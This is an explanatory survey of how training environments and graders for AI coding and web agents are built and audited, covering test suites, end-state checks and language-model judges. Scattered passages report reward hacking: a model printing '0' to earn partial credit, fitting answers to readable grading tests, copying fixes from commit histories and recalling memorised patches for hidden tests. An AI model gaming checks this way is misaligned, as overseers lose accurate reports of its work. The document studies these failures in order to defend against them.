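Tasks that pass these checks can still be useless for training. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the task's report requires checking a version's full identifier, but the tests use its first seven characters. They count this task as unsolvable because the instruction and the grader don't match. In another, the report names the file and the exact text to change, which leaves nothing to work out. To filter out such tasks, they had the model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times and kept those it solved once or twice. About 9,000 environments remained. The filter must also remove some good tasks, because GLM-4.7 has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts at a task it solves one time in five.

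Building the environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each, several hundred times SWE-smith's cost per environment. The attempts and filtering cost another $576,000. The total comes to about $163 per environment kept, but it also covers the roughly 13,000 successful attempts used as training examples.

It is unclear whether real bugs are worth the extra money. Zhao and colleagues had one strong model solve tasks from three collections, then trained a copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on the successful attempts from each. The copy trained on their own collection of real bugs scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.6% for SWE-smith, whose bugs are planted, and 54.8% for SWE-Gym, an older collection of real bugs. They conclude that real data is inherently more effective, but SWE-Gym's real bugs did no better than SWE-smith's planted ones. The variety of repositories could explain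 the result just as well. Zhao and colleagues drew on 5,200 repositories, while SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks come from 128 and SWE-Gym's roughly 2,400 come from 11.

### Inventing projects and copying software

Builders can also create environments without existing repositories. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a pipeline in which a language model proposes a project, such as a command-line optimisation program, and divides it into tasks about the size of one pull request. One agent sets up files with empty functions, another writes strict tests, and a model fills in the functions. The builder controls the subject, the programming language and the kind of work, and no published fix exists for the model to find.

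There is also no outside solution to check the tests against. Zhu and colleagues argue that the tests and the implementation verify each other, because a flaw in either makes the tests fail. That catches many contradictions, but their tests are so strict that the model has to read them to pass. If a test requires the wrong result, a model that can read it may produce that result, and the environment will look sound. The pipeline does restore the original tests before grading, in case the model has edited them.

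Models were trained to imitate 704 attempts collected from 28 projects. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on about 3,300 attempts from R2E-Gym scored 19.0%. On a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce a bug, the first model scored 4.5% and the R2E-Gym model scored 0.7%. The first model's training included 183 attempts at writing such tests, so this result mainly shows the value of choosing which types of task to train on.

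Existing software can also be used to grade a model's code. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, propose "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. They suggest starting with command-line tools for encryption and moving on to websites and games. The proposal contains no experiment, and their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the idea because it builds training environments.

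Barnett and colleagues estimate that the 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 amount to about six years of human work, at five minutes each, and that reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining (the initial text-prediction stage) would need about 10,000 years' worth. They argue that copying existing programs could help fill this gap, because software is abundant, large programs make long tasks, and the original program can supply the correct output for any input. They concede that thorough tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need exact copies. A finite set of tests also cannot establish that two programs behave identically. Popular open-source programs are probably in a model's pretraining text, so a model could pass by recalling the code, which makes obscure programs better targets.

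### Putting tools on top of a database

Office and consumer tasks need an application whose records change. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that generated 1,000 such applications in areas like shopping, travel and finance. A language model first expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios with ten tasks each.

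The pipeline writes the tasks first and derives the rest of the environment from them. If a task is to cancel the latest order and refund it, the database needs tables for orders and refunds, and the sample data needs a customer with an order to cancel. The model then designs the tools and writes the code that carries out each tool call as a database operation. An average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. For each task, the model then writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt, and a language model uses that comparison to score the attempt.

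The pipeline runs each piece of generated code and returns any error message to the model, for up to five rounds. Between 87% and 88% of the databases, sample data and programs succeeded, with an average of 1.13 tries. A hundred environments cost about $57.

Environments whose code runs can still contain bugs. When Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs, but the inspecting models judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked, meaning that no attempt could succeed. During training, each of three models never solved between 24% and 28% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, and some must be, but blocked tasks would also go unsolved and could account for up to half of that share.

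A simpler design would skip the code and have a language model invent each tool's response. Wang and colleagues tested this by training with GPT-5 as the environment, using the same tasks and tools. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 before training, 65.9 after reinforcement learning in the coded environments and 52.5 after training with GPT-5's responses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was only 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the coded environments' advantage to their consistent state, since a language model inventing responses may refer to an order that no longer exists. The coded environments were also faster because they didn't need to call GPT-5 at each step.

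### Cloning and repairing websites

Training on live websites is risky and often impossible because an agent might place real orders, sites block automated visitors, and trainers can't reset a site to an earlier state. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots and gives it its own database. The agent then opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them. Building a site and its tasks takes an average of 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60.

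A builder who clones a website can query the clone's database directly, which a live site would not allow. One task on a cloned apartment site asks for the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. A short program looks up the listing's name, confirming that the task has an answer, and the grader then requires that name in the model's reply.

Human reviewers found 90% of a small sample of tasks executable, but only 76% of the graders correct. Most grader errors came from resets. The sites fill their databases with random data, and a reset that doesn't reuse the random seed produces different data, such as different apartments. The stored answer is then out of date, and the grader rejects a correct reply. Rerunning the lookup program reveals the error. Of 136 sites that Chae and colleagues examined for failures, 39 never worked properly, often because the start-up script was missing or no tasks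 were generated.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts on 97 sites, which raised its score on WebArena-Lite from 7.9% to 13.9%. The websites in that benchmark were not among those cloned. The copies preserve a site's functions better than the details of its appearance, and sites built around video or documents are hard to copy. Li and colleagues note in their survey that builders have established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but few to measure how closely it resembles the real thing.

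A website that a model invents from a description has no original to match, and it can look convincing but be unusable. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues generated 500 websites across six fields, including banking, education and healthcare. The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of their tasks could be completed. Zhang and colleagues sort the defects into broken links and unreachable pages, placeholder or invalid content, contradictions between pages, and missing steps, such as a form without a submit button. Missing steps were less common than bad links or bad content but were the most likely to block a task.

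The pipeline describes each site as pages, links, database records and tasks. Programs check the links and data formats, language models look for subtler faults, and a repair step fixes one defect at a time, starting with those that cause others. Repair stops when no critical defect remains and every task has a working sequence of actions. The final sites averaged 3.3 defects, and 94.8% of their tasks were feasible. People who tried the tasks completed 91.4% of them, up from 36.9% on the raw sites. The programs alone raised the feasible share only to 53.2%, so whole tasks need to be tested as well as links.

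Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network by reinforcement learning on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others. Training on the raw sites worked badly, even with partial credit for progress through a task. Training on verified sites worked better, even with a reward only at the end of each task, and adding partial credit gave the highest success rate, 58.7%. When they removed only the check for missing steps, the share of tasks that were feasible fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the network's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

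This is the most direct evidence that faulty environments harm reinforcement learning, but the network has fewer than 10 million parameters and only chooses among the actions available on a page. A large language model has already learned how websites usually work, so training on faulty ones may harm it less. But it may also be better at finding and exploiting faults that let it score without doing the task.

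### Making 23 collections work together

By mid-2026, researchers had published many collections of agent tasks, each with its own file formats, installation images and grading scripts. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, combines 23 of them into a set of roughly 365,000 tasks, made up of about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 web-search questions. Prime Intellect, which sells computing for AI training, kept each collection's scoring method but standardised how tasks load, where the images are stored and when the grading files become visible.

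Some collections leave the grading tests where the model can read them. R2E-Gym's images contain a readable folder of these tests, so a model in training could fit its answer to them. This is harmless if the tests are added only after the attempt. Prime Intellect removes such files and restores them for scoring. The attempt and the grading still take place in the same container, so a model could tamper with something the grader relies on. The company plans to separate the two.

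To filter the tasks, Prime Intellect ran each grader on untouched code, which must fail, and on the reference solution, which must pass. It retried failures up to ten times to distinguish broken tasks from flaky ones, whose results vary from run to run. The table includes three collections of real bugs not described above: SWE-Lego, Multi-SWE (seven languages other than Python) and SWE-rebench-V2 (20 languages).

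| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE (Zhao and colleagues) | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The last figure is high partly because Prime Intellect dropped entire languages whose images were broken. The 15% for Scale-SWE is more surprising, since every task had passed the same two kinds of test when Zhao and colleagues built it. An environment can work on its builder's machines and fail elsewhere, for example because a test needs a network connection or depends on timing. Fu and colleagues also found that the reference solutions to about 2,500 of the 21,300 tasks in an earlier version of SWE-rebench failed on their machines.

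Such failures can also begin partway through training. In one project that used OpenEnv to teach a model to paint with code, an attempt scored zero whenever the drawing program timed out, as if the painting had been bad. Under GRPO, such a zero also lowers the group's mean, which makes the other attempts look better than they were. The developer changed the environment to return no score after a timeout and left those attempts out of the group.

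The 365,000 tasks include collections that Prime Intellect had not yet filtered. Its two checks also can't detect a grader that is too strict, because a reference solution always passes its own tests.

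## Unit tests and end-state checks as graders

A test suite that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct programs or accept wrong ones. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) therefore requires that the reference solution pass the suite and that plausible wrong programs fail it. The second requirement is harder to check because nobody can list every wrong program in advance.

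### From test results to a reward

In a programming-contest problem, a test is an input paired with an expected output. The reward is usually all-or-nothing, as it is for repository tasks, where a patch must pass both the fail-to-pass tests and the "pass-to-pass" tests that protect existing behaviour.

Suppose the date library needs a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes this:

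```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns True for every year divisible by 4. In the modern calendar, however, a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| Test input | Correct answer | Function's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | True | True | Pass |
| 2023 | False | False | Pass |
| 2000 | True | True | Pass |
| 1900 | False | True | Fail |

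With only the first three tests, the wrong function gets the full reward, and training makes the mistake more likely. Adding the fourth test reduces the reward to 0. Testing random years is much less reliable than choosing 1900, because only three years in every 400 expose the mistake. Even 100 random tests would miss it 47% of the time.

Under partial credit, the function would score 0.75 on the four tests. Partial credit is meant to help with hard problems, where every rollout in a group often fails. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with all-or-nothing reward on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, keeping everything else the same. With GRPO, partial credit sped up a DeepSeek model's early learning, but the final success rates were nearly equal, at 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. Given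 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 55.6% of problems with partial credit and 57.6% without. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing after a third of the training gave no clear advantage either.

The partial scores did vary within groups, so a lack of signal can't explain the result. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In the leap-year example, a program that returns False for every year passes about 76% of tests on random years, while one that applies the full rule but returns "yes" or "no" passes none, though it needs only a trivial repair.

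Models can also learn to collect partial credit without attempting the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model received a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. It learned to write programs that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

A much smaller bonus may be safer. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the share passed for anything in between. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, from 67.8 to 68.4. The gain was larger, from 66.0 to 67.2, when the suite included unfiltered tests, some of which rejected correct programs. Partial credit helps there because a correct program that fails one faulty test still gets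 some reward. But the small size of the bonus matters only in groups where some rollout passes every test, because in other groups GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

Graders also need time limits, since a program can give the right answers too slowly to be useful. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs "slow positives" when the tests accept them. A limit has little effect if the inputs are small. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 numbers takes about 500,000 comparisons, which finish almost at once, but a list of a million takes about 500 billion. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore uses separate sets of tests for correctness and speed. A tight limit can also fail a good program because the grading machine is busy.

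### Keeping the answers out of reach

Prime Intellect hides the grading tests until the attempt is over, and benchmarks do the same. SWE-bench gives the model the issue and the old code but not the tests. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, adds the test files after the attempt, runs them and then removes them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

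The model also must not have access to the repository's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Hiding files doesn't stop a model from using an answer it memorized in pretraining. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1, and added it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A training task with this flaw rewards the model for recalling the published fix.

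### Having language models write the tests

Many training problems come with too few tests. About 4,000 problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems, have five or fewer. A language model can write more tests, but if it also has to supply the expected outputs, it must solve the problem correctly each time. Ye and colleagues avoid this by having the model write a program that generates inputs, then running a known correct solution on them to get the outputs.

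One example involves a row of up to 50 boxes, each holding 1 to 50 candies of a single colour. Starting from a given box, Tanya must eat at least *k* candies with as little walking as possible. Each box she eats from must hold more candies than the last one, and they must be a different colour from the last box's. If she can't reach *k*, the answer is −1.

The model first turns the problem's limits into a validator, a program that rejects illegal inputs such as a row of 51 boxes or a fourth colour. It then writes a generator with separate functions for typical, extreme and complex inputs. The extreme inputs for this problem include a single box and a row of 50 boxes with one candy each. The reference solution runs on the inputs that pass the validator. The pipeline drops any that have no valid answer or take too long, and for the rest, the solution's output becomes the expected answer.

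This leaves around 100 tests per problem, too many to run on every rollout. To choose among them, Ye and colleagues have models of different sizes write faulty solutions, imitating programmers of different skill levels. They keep the tests that expose these faults and those with the longest and shortest inputs, about 20 per problem.

They measured the tests by the share of wrong programs that failed them. TACO's original tests caught 89.3%.

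| Model that wrote the tests | Tests kept after checking | Problems that got usable tests | Wrong programs caught by all tests | Wrong programs caught by the reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 75.8% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 63.1% | 84.7% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion) | 52.1% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 86.9% |

The checks are essential, because they removed a quarter of even the strongest model's tests. The detection rates may be somewhat too high, since the wrong programs used to measure them came from the same method as those used to choose the reduced set, and real rollouts may contain other mistakes.

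A generator can also produce tests that add little. For the typical candy inputs, the generator printed in the paper draws *k* from 1 to 2,000, but Tanya can never eat more than 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 candies. The answer to at least 36% of these tests is therefore −1, whatever the boxes hold. If the reward is all-or-nothing, this only makes the suite weaker than its size suggests, but with partial credit, a program that always prints −1 would earn over a third of the marks on those tests.

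Ye and colleagues then trained each of four 7-billion-parameter models twice with GRPO, once with TACO's original tests and once with the generated ones. For every model, the generated tests led to a higher average score on three coding benchmarks, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. (The paper's printed averages for one model differ by 4 points, but the individual benchmark scores give a difference of 1.2.) The gains are small, but they suggest that generated tests can replace those written for contests.

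Newer methods aim tests at particular mistakes. Zhang, Yan and colleagues show the test-writing model programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and keep a new test only if at least one of these programs fails it. They then group the tests by which faulty programs each one catches and pick from every group, so that 40 tests don't all catch the same mistake. With an all-or-nothing reward and the same number of tests, training on this selection gave 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4 for the existing collection they started from. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a test-writing model against the model that writes the code, with tests tailored to each attempted solution. If the test-writing model predicts the wrong output for a valid input, the pipeline substitutes the reference solution's output and keeps the test.

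Validators written by language models also make mistakes. In Zhang, Yan and colleagues' audit, the validators rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were invalid. An invalid input can fail a correct program, because the problem doesn't define the right answer for it and correct programs may handle it differently. If the invalid tests were spread evenly, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would have none, and almost every correct program would fail. The model could hardly have learned under those conditions, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in some of the problems.

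All these methods need a reference solution, and comparing outputs works only if each input has a single right answer. Writing tests for repository tasks is even harder. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests failed on the gold patch. Running every new test on the gold patch catches these faulty tests with little effort.

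### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified, the subset of 500 tasks that developers had already inspected, for tests that accept the gold patch but reject other correct repairs. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of these tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because the audit covered only these harder tasks, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks put it at about 16% or more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

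In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular implementation. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the maintainer's fix introduced but the issue does not mention. A correct fix that uses any other name fails at the import, before any checks run.

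In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one function. The task describes only the last issue, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even though they had made the requested repair correctly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Of the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow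 tests.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which they couldn't have done if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check so little that incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. In other tasks, a model may guess or remember the missing detail.

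OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write them in a pull request to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the task's description omits. The developers have no reason to allow for a different solution.

Both audits concern benchmarks, but training sets such as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym use the same format. As Rajan notes, attempts in these sets also qualified as training examples by passing the tests, and some of the accepted patches were wrong. If a training task had pyreverse's flaw, a correct repair would earn the reward only if it happened to use the name `get_annotation`, and the model would learn to guess names.

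Builders can put the required names in the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues' pipeline does, or make the tests more flexible. In FrontierCode, a language model edits the tests to match the names and error messages in the submitted solution, and the edited tests then run as usual. This keeps the exactness of programmatic grading, but an edit that is too lenient could let a wrong solution pass.

### Checking what else has changed

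An end-state check on an agent's work must establish that the requested change happened (the postcondition) and that nothing else changed (the frame condition). In software tasks, pass-to-pass tests partly check the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested checks of both conditions in two environments by taking correct runs, adding one deliberate mistake to each, and grading the result.

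AppWorld simulates everyday apps. One of its tasks is to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner, and the correct run sends three requests. Abrich's altered run sends the last request twice. The tests check that existing requests are intact and use the recipient to match each new request to an expected payment. The altered run passes because both copies match the same expected payment and no test counts the requests.

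Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat added extra records in five of the templates. The tests caught these records in three templates but missed them in the other two, which accounted for six tasks. However, the tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left something out or entered a wrong value.

WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a business application that runs in a browser. Its form grader checks the requested fields and relies on a script in the page to set a flag if any other field changes. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran only after submission, it accepted all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Grading after every entry caught most of these changes but missed a text field filled in last, probably because the browser reports the change only when the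 cursor leaves the field. Storing the flag outside the page solved the problem in all 12 cases tested.

In AppWorld, a test that counts the new requests is enough to reject the duplicates. But someone has to think of each such test, and the next unwanted change may be of a different kind. In one archived run, the task was to add songs to a queue. The agent also started playing music, and the repaired tests still accepted the run.

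A more general check compares the whole state before and after the attempt. The grader saves a copy of the database at the start and another at the end, then lists every record that was added, altered or deleted. It ignores values that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and requires the rest of the list to match the expected changes exactly. In the dinner task, this check would detect a fourth request even if nobody had foreseen it. Abrich notes that τ-bench, an earlier benchmark for agents that use tools, compares the final database with a goal state.

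Many tasks, however, have several acceptable end states. If two flights tie for the lowest price, an agent asked for the cheapest may book either, and a comparison with one stored result would reject correct runs that booked the other. The builder also has to decide which side effects are harmless, such as a new entry in a search history. An exact comparison therefore reduces false positives but can add false negatives.

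How much these gaps affect training is unknown. Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner template, and their formulas would give the full reward to a run that sent a request twice. Training would therefore neither penalize the mistake nor encourage it. Of 249 published runs that created such a request, 29 sent the same call twice, but all 29 failed, so none earned an undeserved pass. Abrich, whose company develops tools for checking automated actions, did not train a model on the faulty tests.

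### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

Even a perfect test of what code does doesn't measure how well the code is written. A patch can pass and still be hard to read, duplicate an existing function or rewrite files unrelated to the issue. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR used this figure to adjust for variation in reviewers' decisions.

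After the adjustment, maintainers would have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke other code or didn't resolve the issue. Patches in the second group are ordinary false positives that better tests could have caught.

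The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code. Among the patches that the tests rejected, the reviewers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because the audit chose tasks that a strong model kept failing.

FrontierCode is designed to grade some of what ordinary tests leave out. One program checks that the patch changes only permitted files and stays within a size limit. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there wouldn't detect the fault. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero.

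One task requires every warning in a C++ project to be printed with a function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a condition for accepting the patch, so the patch failed.

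In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark is Cognition's own. This kind of grading also takes far more work than reusing a project's tests. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total, and a language model still had to read the patch to score qualities such as readability.

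## Language models as graders

No exact check can determine whether an answer to a medical question is clear, safe and complete. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes older automatic scores, which measure similarity to a reference text, as ineffective for open-ended questions. Developers therefore have a language model, often called a judge, grade the answers.

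Builders can sometimes avoid this by rewriting a task so that a program can grade it, but the model may learn less from the new format. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats by generating graduate-level problems on the same topics in each and training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The model's average score on eight tests rose from 13.3 to 25.2 with multiple-choice questions, 31.2 with numerical answers, and 31.8 with answers such as equations and matrices. Multiple choice probably did worst because a model can work backwards from the options. Numerical answers did almost as well as the complex ones, so rewriting is a good solution for problems that can end in a number, but medical answers and business reports can't be reduced to one.

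### Bringing out the ability to judge

A model that can tell good work from bad may still grade badly when a developer simply asks it for a verdict. It may favour the longer answer, or the one that cites an authority. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested model judges on seven such biases. On the authority cases, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B rose from 0.510 with an ordinary prompt to 0.748 with a prompt that named and described the bias. On the length cases, its accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.916 when it criticised its first verdict and then judged again.

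The model's weights didn't change, so the better prompts brought out an ability it already had. Stronger models need less help, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on three of the seven biases with the ordinary prompt. But a developer can only name a bias in the prompt if someone has already noticed it.

Training can also improve a model's judgement if the model already has some latent ability to judge. Aggarwal and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to judge mathematical solutions. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model rose by about 10 percentage points, while that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

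### Comparing an answer with a reference

Grading is easiest when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. Even then, mathematics needs judges because the same expression can be written in many forms. Math-verify, a widely used checking program, treated −4ni and −4in as different because they differed in symbol order and formatting.

Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, and kept 168 on which two human annotators agreed. Math-verify was right in 5.95% of them and o3 in 94.05%. Because the sample includes only disagreements, these figures don't show how often math-verify fails overall. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the annotators in 95.24% of the cases.

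The choice of grader made a large difference in training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on their Principia Collection of 248,748 problems with complex answers and on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers.

| Grader | Average after training on DeepScaleR | Average after training on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
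| Math-verify (program) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier (1.5-billion-parameter judge) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The small judge agreed with the annotators in 82.7% of the disputed cases, yet training with it on Principia made the model worse. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect judge can do great damage. The judge may also have been less accurate on the answers of the model in training, which the 82.7% doesn't measure because the disputed answers came from GPT-OSS models.

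GPT-OSS-120B had also supplied the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts, so the trained model could have scored higher by learning to answer as GPT-OSS-120B does. That can't explain the whole improvement, because scores also rose on the AIME competitions, which have official numerical answers.

### Comparing answers with each other

Without a reference answer, a judge can score each answer separately or compare answers in pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that separate scores can miss small differences, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Aggarwal and colleagues judge each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so the 28 pairs formed by eight rollouts require 56 verdicts. Another version of their method needs only 14, because it picks one rollout at random and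 compares the other seven with it, again in both orders.

They tested these options by training Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts, with the same model as judge. ArenaHard 2.0 measures how often another model prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline's. On its hard prompts, the win rate was 6.4% before training, 5.3% after training with separate scores, 6.3% with the comparison that uses less compute and 8.5% with all pairs. The margins of error are about 0.8 points, so only comparing all pairs clearly helped. In creative writing, even separate scores raised the win rate from 6.9% to 12.4%, and all pairs raised it to 14.7%.

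### Scoring against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues use a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word pitfalls so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache.

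| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests paracetamol and mentions its dose limit | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids telling the reader to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Answer A earns 2.6 of 3.9 points, a reward of 0.67, and answer B earns 2.3 points, or 0.59. B gives dangerous advice but scores only slightly lower, because points it earns elsewhere offset the mistake. FrontierCode's rule that an answer that fails a blocker scores zero would prevent this.

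The judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better than the fixed weights in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
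|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped about as much as reference answers, and rubrics based on reference answers helped most. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

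In the main comparison, though, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit this particular judge. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem. Using a rubric improved results there by at most 7% relative to scoring without one, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Rubrics can also supplement programs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either kind alone.

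### Training a judge, and letting a model judge itself

Training a judge requires examples with known verdicts. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the model they planned to improve, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each solution correct or incorrect. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B as the judge on 18,774 of these examples, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.

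They used this judge and several others to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems without reference answers. The scores are averages over five mathematics competitions.

| Judge | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models, which output a score without reasoning | 36.1 |
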